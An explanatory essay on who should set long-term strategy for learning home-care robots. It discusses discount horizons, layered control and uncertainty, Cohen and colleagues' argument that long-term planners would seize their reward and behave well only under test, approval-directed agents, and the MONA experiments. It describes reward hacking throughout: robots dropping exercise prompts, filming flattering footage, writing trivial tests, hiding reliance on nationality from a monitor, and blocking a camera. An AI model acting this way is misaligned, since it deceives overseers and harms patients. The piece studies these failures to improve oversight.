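# Human control over long-term strategy in learning robots operating under uncertainty

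## Acting, adapting and planning in a learning robot

A learning robot is a physical machine whose behaviour changes with data, either during training or in use. A machine that gets better at grasping cups with practice is a learning robot, while an industrial arm that repeats one programmed weld is not. A learning robot's behaviour can drift from what its designers tested, so they have to decide how much of it may change. They also have to decide who sets the robot's long-term strategy, meaning which goals it pursues, and in what order, over a span much longer than any single action.

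Home care is a good setting for studying that decision, because the robot works for months beside someone who may be frail or forgetful, or may have changed their mind since last week. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, describes a wheeled robot called Robbie in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, whether he wants to exercise. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) runs the robot. Wider use is probably some years off. 龚 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* ("When will home robots come through the door?"), reports that the industry expects robots for fetching, tidying and non-medical help for older people to be among the first to reach ordinary homes, within three to five years.

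Robbie mostly follows a programmed protocol. Suppose a more capable successor also learns from what happens in the home, where it looks after a patient with early dementia who lives with a spouse. A therapist visits occasionally. The spouse is usually the robot's operator, the person who directs or supervises it while it is in use.

### Four time scales

The robot's fastest decisions are motor corrections. If a wheel hits the edge of a rug while the robot is carrying a glass, it has to adjust its grip and balance within milliseconds. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid robot maker Figure describes a control system in which a neural network makes these corrections, issuing commands a thousand times a second. People take about a fifth of a second to react, so they can't share in these decisions as they happen. They can only cap speed and force beforehand or switch the machine off.

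Over minutes, the robot already chooses the steps of a task, though a person could choose them instead. Figure's humanoid empties and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, a sequence of 61 actions with no human help. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers several systems, including Hi Robot, which issues a new subtask about once a second and whenever its user interjects.

People still largely set the day's schedule. Robbie's protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, covers exercise, meals, medicine and the evening routine. The clock triggers some entries and sensors trigger others. The prompts about washing, for example, come only after Brian Marquis has entered the bathroom. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes another household, where the robot suggests a walk with the participant's wife when the temperature passes 65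 degrees Fahrenheit. The same project's robot has begun to pick such moments for itself. UNH (2026) describes it as generating prompts on its own according to need.

The care routine also changes over months. In the UNH pilots, which involve five families for about six months each, researchers make these changes after talking to the household. One man asked for a daily reminder to wear the right shoes on walks and later found it intrusive. A learning robot could have registered that he kept waving the reminder away and dropped it without being asked. Whether a robot should have that power is much harder to say than whether it should control its own grip, and there is the least evidence about it. A researcher following a companion robot in a Californian care home told UC Davis Health (2026) that short trials show whether an interaction works once or twice, but that what happens over months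 is unknown.

### Policy, reward and horizon

A policy is the rule, usually learned, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error branch of machine learning, designers assign a number called the reward to each step, such as +1 when the patient finishes a glass of water or −5 when the robot bumps into a chair. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many robot policies are instead learned by imitating human demonstrations, but the calculations involved in looking ahead are easiest to see with rewards.

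That arithmetic turns on the discount factor, written γ, a number between zero and one that shrinks rewards according to how many steps away they are. The quantity the policy learns to increase is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ near zero the robot is short-sighted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and with γ near one later rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, as care does not.

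A robot's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a reward of one at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The endless future therefore carries the same weight as 100 undiscounted steps. The weight of a reward declines gradually with distance, to 37% of its full value at 100 steps and less than 1% at 500. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give 1/(1 − γ) steps as the usual rule of thumb for the horizon. They also point out that the horizon in physical time is this number multiplied by the interval between decisions, so the same discount factor can produce very different horizons in seconds.

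| Decisions | Horizon when γ = 0.99 | γ needed for a horizon of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a second | 0.1 seconds | 0.99999999988 |
| 10 a second | 10 seconds | 0.999999988 |
| 1 a minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.999993 |
| 1 an hour | about 4 days | 0.9996 |
| 1 a day | 100 days | 0.99 |

Taking a fast policy and pushing γ towards one tends not to produce a far-sighted robot, for reasons Tallec and colleagues explain. If the robot acts ten times a second, each action lasts a tenth of a second and barely alters the long-run total. The shorter the interval, the smaller the difference between a good action and a bad one. The learner's estimation error does not shrink with the interval, so it eventually exceeds that difference. In their experiments, two standard algorithms collapsed when the time steps became small. They also built an algorithm that copes much better, so the problem can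 be at least partly overcome.

Another approach is to have the controller act at a slower pace. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) worked with a simulated engine in which the overall pattern of combustion can change about 25 times more slowly than the waves circle the chamber. Their controllers learned more reliably after the researchers reformulated the problem so that the controller could act at the slower pace. A care robot works in a very different setting, but it has the same difficulty in a far worse form, since milliseconds and months differ by a factor of billions.

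### Layered control

Engineers commonly use layered control, in which a slow planner sets tasks and a fast controller carries them out, each with its own update rate and time horizon. Kungurtsev, Naibei and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, design a care robot this way. Its planner picks tasks such as feeding or cleaning, and its controller moves the body.

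Humanoid builders generally use three layers, numbered from the top down. System 2 is a reasoning model that takes in images and language and chooses the next subtask. System 1 is a learned action model that turns the subtask and camera images into movement commands. System 0 keeps the body balanced and executes the motion. In Qin and colleagues' illustration, System 2 decides to open a drawer, System 1 reaches for the handle, and System 0 tracks the pull. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement common in *HomeBody*, although their own robot omits the middle layer. System 2 typically makes a few decisions a second or fewer, System 1 makes between 30 and 200, and System 0 makes up to 1,000.

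Builders disagree about what belongs in System 0, and their choice affects how much of the robot can change with data. Qin and colleagues reserve the name for explicit calculation, such as solving for the joint angles that put a hand in a given place. Figure's System 0 is a learned network that was trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. *HODAgent* (2026), another humanoid design, also puts a learned whole-body controller in the bottom layer. Robots like these have no hand-written layer that engineers can read line by line.

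The signal one layer passes to the next matters as much to a supervisor. Figure's System 2 sends System 1 a string of numbers that only the network can interpret, so a person can't read it and veto it. Other robots pass down a sentence, a path drawn on an image or a set of waypoints. A spouse can veto a sentence such as "fetch the blue pill box". Qin and colleagues note that the numerical signal carries more information and is harder to monitor, while readable signals can be checked but can express less.

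Two experiments in Qin and colleagues' survey show how much performance depends on which layer makes the final decision. Both paired OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, acting as planner, with a smaller learned action policy. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy alone succeeded 6.91% of the time and the planner alone 15.56%. Success fell to 5.83% when the planner named a subgoal and left the policy to carry it out, but rose to 23.61% when the planner could revise each movement the policy proposed. The other experiment ran three trials on each of 20 tasks from a different set, RoboLab. The planner succeeded in 90.0% of trials alone, 58.3% when it chose at each step whether to act or delegate, and 96.7% when it reviewed the policy's proposals. Review had the highest success rate in both experiments, though its lead over the planner alone on RoboLab was only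 four trials out of sixty, which is weak evidence. The drop under free delegation there was much larger. Review was also the slowest arrangement on RoboLab, at 14.8 minutes against 4.4 for delegation, and a person checking every movement would be slower than the model that did the reviewing here.

Although System 2 is the top layer, it does not set long-term strategy. In *DSWAM* (2026), a system for fine manipulation, the planner processes five recent camera frames every two seconds and chooses the next step of a request that a person has already made. The action model determines how to carry out that step. HomeBody likewise starts from an instruction, such as tidying the kitchen. These top layers work over seconds and minutes. For now, people handle the day's schedule and changes over months.

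### Four kinds of uncertainty

Robots and people hand decisions to each other largely because somebody is unsure of something, and what they are unsure of matters a good deal. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers in their field have defined these terms in contradictory ways. Four kinds of uncertainty are worth distinguishing for the care robot.

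The most familiar kind of uncertainty is about the world, as when the pill box is not on the shelf where the robot last saw it. Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, note that a robot's surroundings change at several speeds: objects move in front of it, furniture shifts between visits, and the seasons change. The robot can usually resolve such uncertainty by looking again or consulting its memory, and a spouse who had to answer every question would soon switch it off. This favours letting the robot resolve the uncertainty itself, except where a person knows something no sensor will reveal, such as that a daughter took the box to the pharmacy.

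Competence uncertainty is the robot's uncertainty about whether it can carry out the task in the present situation. The robot has found the box and now has to take out one small tablet without spilling the rest. The company Figure has shown its humanoid doing this, but a demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate, and skills often fail in new settings. At the Wuzhen trade fair that 龚 visited, a robot dog couldn't demonstrate its ability to find lost objects because the hall was too busy. The natural arrangement is for the robot to do what it does reliably and pass the rest to a person, but this works only if the robot is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Qin and colleagues warn that when a model picks one option from a list and attaches a probability, that probability reflects a preference among the options offered, not the chance that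 the robot will succeed at the action, which in this example is grasping the tablet.

Goal uncertainty is the robot's uncertainty about what people want from it, which it cannot resolve by observation or practice. The man with the shoe reminder, for example, wanted the reminder at first and later did not, and only he could say so. The robot therefore needs to ask people what they want, and to ask again later. This also raises the question of whom to ask. Kungurtsev and colleagues require their care robot to serve both the person's desires and the person's well-being as the health authorities see it, and these can conflict, as when a parent does not want to exercise.

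The last doubt is whether the person in charge is right. The spouse comes home and tells the robot to bring the evening tablets, but its log shows that the patient took them an hour ago. The robot can find and fetch the tablets, and it has no doubt that everyone wants the patient to be safe. Deference means letting a person decide, or stop an action, when the robot could have acted alone. It is a sound response to the other doubts about people and tasks, but here it leads to a double dose if the log is correct. The log could be wrong, though, and nobody controls a robot that may overrule its operator whenever it calculates that the operator is mistaken. It is better to rely on a source other than the robot or its operator, such as a pharmacist the robot can call or a rule, fixed in advance, about the interval between doses.

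In practice, the four kinds of uncertainty occur together and are hard to tell apart. For example, the robot may ask the patient to exercise and he says no. The microphone may have misheard him, or the robot may demonstrate the exercises too badly for him to follow. He may dislike them, or he may have forgotten why his therapist prescribed them and would agree if he remembered.

### Where adaptation becomes strategy

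Kunze and colleagues remark that the user of a long-running robot may change its tasks or how it should accomplish them. It makes sense to treat these two kinds of change differently. People have more reason to want a say in which tasks the robot pursues, because that is strategy. Adapting how a task is done is ordinary learning, and few people object to it. For example, *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that helps people with dementia to take their medicine and gives more or less help as their abilities fluctuate, while the task stays the same.

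Suppose the care robot now learns from the patient's reactions. It earns one point for each completed exercise session and loses one for each refusal. The patient dislikes the exercises and refuses four times out of five, so the robot loses an average of 0.6 points per prompt and none by staying quiet. Its policy moves the session from morning to afternoon, then shortens it, then offers it every other day. By spring the robot has stopped prompting the patient, although the posted protocol still includes exercise. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend.

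People with dementia decline slowly. *Exercising with an "Iron Man"* (2019), a design study for a robot exercise coach, argues that long-term exercise at home, led by a therapist, could help to prevent their physical decline. According to *Co-STAR* (2026), cognitive stimulation therapy delays decline by roughly six months, but poor adherence limits what the home version achieves. The robot loses a point as soon as a patient refuses a session, while the benefit of a completed session appears months later.

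Designers could add a bonus of 100 points for mobility that the patient still has after 90 days. Its effect depends on how often the robot makes decisions. With γ = 0.99 and one decision an hour, a reward 90 days away is 2,160 steps off and has a weight of less than a billionth, so the robot still stops asking. With the same γ and one decision a day, the bonus is worth about 40 points today, a little more than the 36 the robot would lose over three months of mostly refused prompts. If the prompts do preserve mobility, the robot keeps asking. In choosing how often the planner runs, the designers have in effect decided whether the patient exercises, and they may not know it.

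The best way to tell whether this is adaptation or a change of strategy is to measure its effect on the goal over the period in which the benefits should appear. The mechanism can't settle the question, because nobody edited the list of tasks and each step only slightly changed how the robot carried them out. Moving the session to the afternoon counts as adaptation, because the patient exercises as much as before. Swapping standing exercises for seated ones may also count, but only the therapist can tell. Letting the sessions lapse is a change of strategy, however gradually it happened. Some cases remain unclear, such as a drop from five sessions a week to four, so somebody has to set a figure for each goal.

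A robot that could never give up on an activity would be worse in other ways. UNH says that its robot "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts, and the man with the shoes shows how that can feel to the recipient. Kungurtsev and colleagues let the person refuse or stop any activity at any time, after a warning if needed. This rule settles what happens in a single session, but not whether a month of refusals should change the care plan. The reasonable course is for the robot to take the record of refusals to the people who can change the plan, starting with the patient. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) similarly calls for dementia robots to adapt over the long term and be "carefully governed" as they do.

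How to govern them is in dispute, and there are four main views:

1. People should supply the long-term plan, and the robot should learn only how to carry out its parts.
2. The robot may make long-term plans itself, provided it stays unsure what people want and so has a reason to ask them and to let them stop it.
3. Control should shift with the robot's measured confidence, so that it acts alone where it is likely to succeed and calls on a person where it is not.
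4. People should fix limits that no amount of learning can alter, and leave the robot free to adapt inside them.

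## The view that people should supply the long-term plan

The care robot did not let the exercise sessions lapse when it had a bonus for mobility after 90 days and a long enough horizon. People who want humans to supply the long-term plan object to this fix because a robot that works towards a score 90 days away has a reason to influence everything that affects the score in the meantime, including its supervisors.

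Suppose the robot produces the mobility score itself by filming the patient once a week as he walks down the hall. Helping him exercise raises the score, but so does filming only on his good mornings, suggesting those mornings for the therapist's visits, or standing where the camera makes his walk look better. Each of these steps looks harmless and earns nothing on the day it is taken. Training reinforces them only if it uses a long horizon, which credits earlier steps for the later bonus.

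A long horizon also lets a machine find strategies that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The surprise was harmless because the designers wanted the program to win and rewarded it for exactly that. A mobility score, by contrast, is only a rough measure of a patient's welfare. If a care robot did something equally baffling for weeks, its overseer might not be able to tell whether it had found a better way to care for the patient or only a better way to raise the score.

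### The argument about long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published the most far-reaching version of this worry in *Science* in April 2024. Their article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that produce plans and prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Their central case is a reinforcement learner that plans far better than people do. If its objective is to maximise reward, and people may at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop when it gets the chance.

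Cohen spelled out the underlying assumptions in September 2024 in an interview with Kraus, who hosted the Center for AI Policy's podcast. They come from an earlier paper of his:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how the world works at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could score highly by interfering with the physical process that delivers its reward.
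4. Experimenting with that process is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking control from people.

Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably seize control of its own reward. After that, it could increase its expected reward only by making interruption less likely. The probability of interruption would never reach zero, so the agent could always use more energy and control over infrastructure to reduce it further. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

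The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent would consider interfering with its reward. Cohen grants that this is far less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He expects it of reinforcement learners because training favours whatever raises reward, and an agent that is open-minded about what raises reward should do better in a complicated world. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not a proof, since training might instead produce a system that pursues something that merely accompanied reward, such as a tidy kitchen. Cohen and colleagues hold that long-term planners generally have an incentive to thwart control, because a robot planning for a tidy kitchen next month, for example, would fall short if somebody switched it off this week.

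The argument assumes that a takeover is possible, but one care robot plainly could not take over a national power grid. The argument needs much less within a home, where a robot with modest abilities could escape effective supervision because the people in charge are a tired spouse and a patient who may not remember the previous day. The harm would also be smaller.

Cohen and colleagues think that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, describes a dilemma. Testers can find out whether a system would escape control only by giving it an opportunity, which it might take. A mock opportunity avoids that risk, but a system that recognises the mock-up has every reason to behave well, since passing leads to deployment. As Cohen told Kraus, researchers could collect years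 of good results from systems that didn't recognise the test and learn nothing about the first one that did. A care robot might easily recognise a laboratory flat, because it has no post and no visiting grandchildren. Tests can still reveal real faults when a robot misbehaves in the laboratory. The argument applies only to passes by capable long-term planners, which tell testers little.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban the development of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It is hard to decide which systems should qualify. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that the only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Cohen accepts that such a law would stop some harmless systems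 and says that it should loosen as the science improves. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, which would cover many robot controllers because they learn from human demonstrations. But the planner directing those controllers may be a general-purpose model with very large training compute, which could bring a robot under the law even if its arms are weak.

Osogami doubts that training compute is the right measure. Much of an agent's ability to plan comes from calculation during use, and training and use are hard to separate in an agent that keeps learning. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they knew that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. For a robot, the effect of this limit depends on what counts as an action. A controller that issues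 ten commands a second reaches 36,000 in an hour, while a planner that picks one activity an hour makes about sixteen choices in a waking day. A limit on long-term strategy would have to count the planner's choices.

### Acting on what an overseer would endorse

Designers who don't want a ban can let an agent learn but shorten its planning horizon. Cohen described one such design to Kraus, in which an agent works with a person inside a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens. Its effects on the outside world come too late to change that reward. Cohen concedes that this would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy. The design would be almost unusable for a robot that helps a patient out of bed.

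Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had suggested a more flexible approach in 2014. His proposal, published on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent, Arthur, that serves a person, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything at the time, so he can direct many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second. The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the decisions.

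Judging plans by what a person would think of them now differs from trying to please that person. Byrnes (2026) draws this contrast in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, following the researcher Abram Demski. A system that maximises the rating a person will eventually give has a reason to deceive them. If the system instead judges its plans by what the person would think of them now, a plan to deceive scores badly because the person would object to it. For example, a care robot that maximised the spouse's evening rating might conceal a missed dose, but one that judged its plans by the spouse's current view of them would reject concealment.

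Christiano expects mistakes in such a system to be fairly mild. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur performs sloppily and somebody notices, whereas a system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. How Hugh rates still matters a great deal. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −200 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for turning back from a sound one, crossing has an expected rating of about −1 and turning back about 0.9, so Arthur turns back. Similarly, a therapist who rated a robot's choices only as right or wrong would teach it to take such risks with a patient on the stairs.

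Byrnes identifies two open problems. An agent considers far too many small plans for a person to evaluate, so it needs a learned model of the person's judgment, and that model may diverge from what the person would actually judge. The person may also have no idea what a sophisticated plan means. Christiano also doubted whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed planning arising inside it, and he thought this doubt was probably the most important to pursue.

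### What MONA changes in training

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a training method from Google DeepMind that turns Christiano's idea into something researchers can test. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E denotes the average over everything that might happen between now and the end of the task. MONA drops the whole expression in brackets and puts a single term in its place:

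r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The term A is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent receives this approval as an immediate reward and optimises over only one step, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

If the therapist's forecast adds one point to an exercise prompt on a scheduled day, the robot's average loss of 0.6 points becomes a gain of 0.4, so it keeps giving the prompts. The robot needs no bonus after 90 days, and how often the planner runs no longer reduces the weight given to the therapist's foresight.

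How well MONA can perform depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A equals the true long-run value of each action under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If A is the value of letting a particular expert take over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. These results show that a short-sighted learner can perform well, but they assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the stated reward, so a patient could still be harmed by a badly chosen reward.

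The same researchers prove a theorem about incentives. They draw each training method as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it. Such an incentive exists when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising. In ordinary training, the action affects the present state, which affects the next, and so on to the end of the task, with a reward at each point. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

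Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, and both depend on the present state. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later. A robot trained this way gains nothing from arranging a flattering camera angle for next month. It can still gain by persuading the therapist that a useless action will help, because it has an incentive to control approval.

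### Three experiments

The theorem concerns what training rewards, but a network may learn something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore built three small environments that allow multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved score by combining at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They compared ordinary training with MONA, using the same step-by-step feedback for both. The environments were all software, with no physical robot.

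In the programming environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a simple problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on the share of tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

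The result depended partly on the rater. Daniel Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why a short-sighted model should avoid trivial tests when a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably gave some credit for thoroughness as well, and that the team had not tried a rater that scored correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for setting up an easy second step, but something else had to make writing good tests more attractive, in this case the rater's slight preference for them.

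In the loan environment, a model had to summarise an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded that limit and was almost never penalised. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality influenced its decisions. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

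This is the most worrying of the three results for anyone who relies on monitoring, because the monitor had access to everything the model wrote and still failed to detect the problem. The penalty was not the cause. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the outcome hardly changed.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent pushes blocks into a hole monitored by a camera. The designers want only one block in the hole, and the session ends when the camera detects one falling in. Each block adds a point, and each step subtracts a hundredth of a point. An agent can score higher by pushing one block in front of the camera and then pushing both blocks into the hole. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent, with a horizon of one step, did not. MONA training also removed this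 behavior from a policy that initially always blocked the camera.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also varied the quality of the approval. The ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, and no real overseer could give approval that good. As the researchers added noise, the agent did the task less reliably and needed a longer horizon to do it well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. Designers of a real robot would have trouble finding that horizon, because it depends on how many steps the hack takes, and they don't know what the hack is.

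### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to improve the overseer's forecasts is to observe what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. After the model wrote its summary, a second model, which no longer learned, made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The optimisation was still short-sighted, but nationality soon affected decisions again.

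The diagram shows why. Once the approval depends on later events, an arrow runs from those events to a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control them, as in ordinary training. Replacing the agent's later self with a fixed model does not help, because the agent can learn to exploit the model.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In the home, they might look like this:

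| Basis of the approval | Example for the care robot | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer would do next | The therapist approves a prompt that fits a plan she could carry out herself | Very safe, but restricts the robot most |
| The overseer's forecast, assuming the robot carries on | She approves a prompt if she can see why it would help | Still quite safe, and used in the main experiments |
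| A stronger forecaster's prediction | She relies on a research team's or a prediction market's estimate | The forecaster may predict a high score without mentioning that it is undeserved |
| A simulation that the overseer completes | She takes over in a simulator and scores the result | The robot gains by nudging her towards an undeserved score |
| A simulation that the robot completes | The robot plays out the next three months in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, except for anything the simulator leaves out |
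| The real outcome | The robot carries on for three months and she scores the result | The same as ordinary training |

The safer options on the list require a clinician to judge a treatment by forecast, though a good clinician would normally judge it by whether it worked. They also conflict with a proposal by Liang and colleagues, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, to show overseers the simulated outcome of an action so that a system gains less by telling people what they want to hear. Flattery needs only one step, so this hindsight may well reduce it, but it also makes it possible again for the system to learn longer schemes. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep the forecasts and find other ways to deal with flattery. That makes sense if longer schemes are the greater danger, which is less clear for a home robot than for the much more capable systems they have in mind.

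### When a model learns to give the approval

An overseer cannot rate every choice a robot makes, so a practical version of MONA would need a model that predicts the ratings. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the data that the MONA team had released for a neural network version of the task. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with ideal approval, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures come from the released data, not from a new training run.

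Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two learned models, one predicting whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and the other whether it was part of a hack. The reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

That gap is weak evidence about learned approval. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and most configurations had only a single run. An agent that has barely learned to push a block has little chance of learning to obstruct a camera, so, as Heath acknowledges, the absence of hacking may reflect poor training as much as safe training. Longer runs might produce a competent agent or one that hacks, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The strong result for MONA in this environment therefore still depends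 on an overseer with ideal foresight.

### Single-step hacks and untrained planning

MONA does nothing to prevent bad actions that are rewarded immediately. In the programming environment, a model could ignore the problem and write a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, though more often under ordinary training, and that the team discouraged it by penalizing long programs. A care robot could win immediate approval more simply, by assuring the spouse that the patient had a good day whether or not he did, or by keeping him quiet in front of the television if the spouse approves of quiet.

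Farquhar and colleagues reply that people can detect and correct such behaviour more easily when it fits within one step, and they advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. A single exercise prompt probably meets that standard, but an afternoon of unsupervised care does not, even if the planner treats it as one decision. The reply seems right for actions that leave a trace and weaker for a reassuring remark to a spouse who was out all day and has no other way to know what happened.

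The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that an overseer rates an action by imagining where it will lead, and may imagine wrongly. Filan, who put this objection to Lindner, gives the example of an AI that is writing a book. A reader approves the opening paragraph because the finished book seems likely to sell, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Short-sighted training then rewards the first step of a long and harmful plan. MONA protects best against plans whose early steps look pointless or strange, such as blocking a camera, but a plan that looks sensible at every step can still earn approval.

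A model may also plan ahead without being trained to. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that short-sighted training can produce a policy that works over longer spans. They also note that a model with an instilled "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. This possibility is close to Christiano's worry that goals could arise inside an approval-directed agent, and the theorem doesn't address it.

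The gap is serious for robots because their planners are often general-purpose models that have already learned a lot elsewhere. Short-sighted training in the home would remove one source of long-term schemes, but not necessarily any tendency to scheme that the model had already learned. The agent that unlearned its camera-blocking is encouraging, but it blocked the camera openly during training, when the method could correct it. A planner that behaved well in training and schemed later would bring back Cohen's problem with tests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using a separate AI, built to understand the world rather than pursue goals, to watch for dangerous actions.

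Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think people can still detect and patch those systems' reward hacking. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since it discards good strategies that overseers can't foresee along with the bad ones. They make an exception where even rare disguised failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. A robot's handling of medicine and falls could qualify, even if its abilities are modest.

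### The therapist's plan in the home

Under this scheme, the patient, the spouse and the therapist would first agree on a plan, such as five exercise sessions a week. The robot would learn when to ask, what to say and how to demonstrate each movement. It would earn approval for moving a session to the afternoon if the therapist could see that the patient is livelier then, but not for letting the sessions lapse, no matter how many refusals that avoided.

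The therapist would be a better overseer for exercise than the spouse because she knows what the sessions are for, but she is rarely there. A robot that makes one choice a minute makes 960 in a sixteen-hour day, and she might rate a few dozen on a visit. A learned model would have to supply the remaining ratings, and Heath found uncertain results with that approach.

The therapist would also see how the patient was progressing, and a sensible one would take that into account. But if she raised her rating of everything the robot did before a good month, she would restore the link between outcomes and approval that the method needs to avoid. She could instead use what she had learned to revise the plan with the family. People, rather than the robot, would then draw the long-term lesson, although it would inevitably affect her later ratings too. Nobody has measured how strong that link can be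 before the method stops working.

Between visits, the robot would depend on her earlier judgement. A model trained in March to give standing exercises high scores would still give them high scores in June, after the patient's balance had failed, until somebody gave it new ratings.

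## The view that a robot may plan if it is unsure what people want

A robot that planned ahead on its own might have noticed the patient's balance failing and suggested seated exercises without waiting for new ratings from the therapist. Stuart Russell, who joined Cohen in calling for a ban on the most capable long-term planners, also argues that even very intelligent machines could be safe if designers built them on a different principle. On this view, foresight is dangerous when the robot is certain about the wrong goal.

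Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses "the standard model" to mean the usual way of building AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. That works for Go, but in a home people almost never manage to write down everything they care about. The mobility bonus, for example, also rewarded flattering footage.

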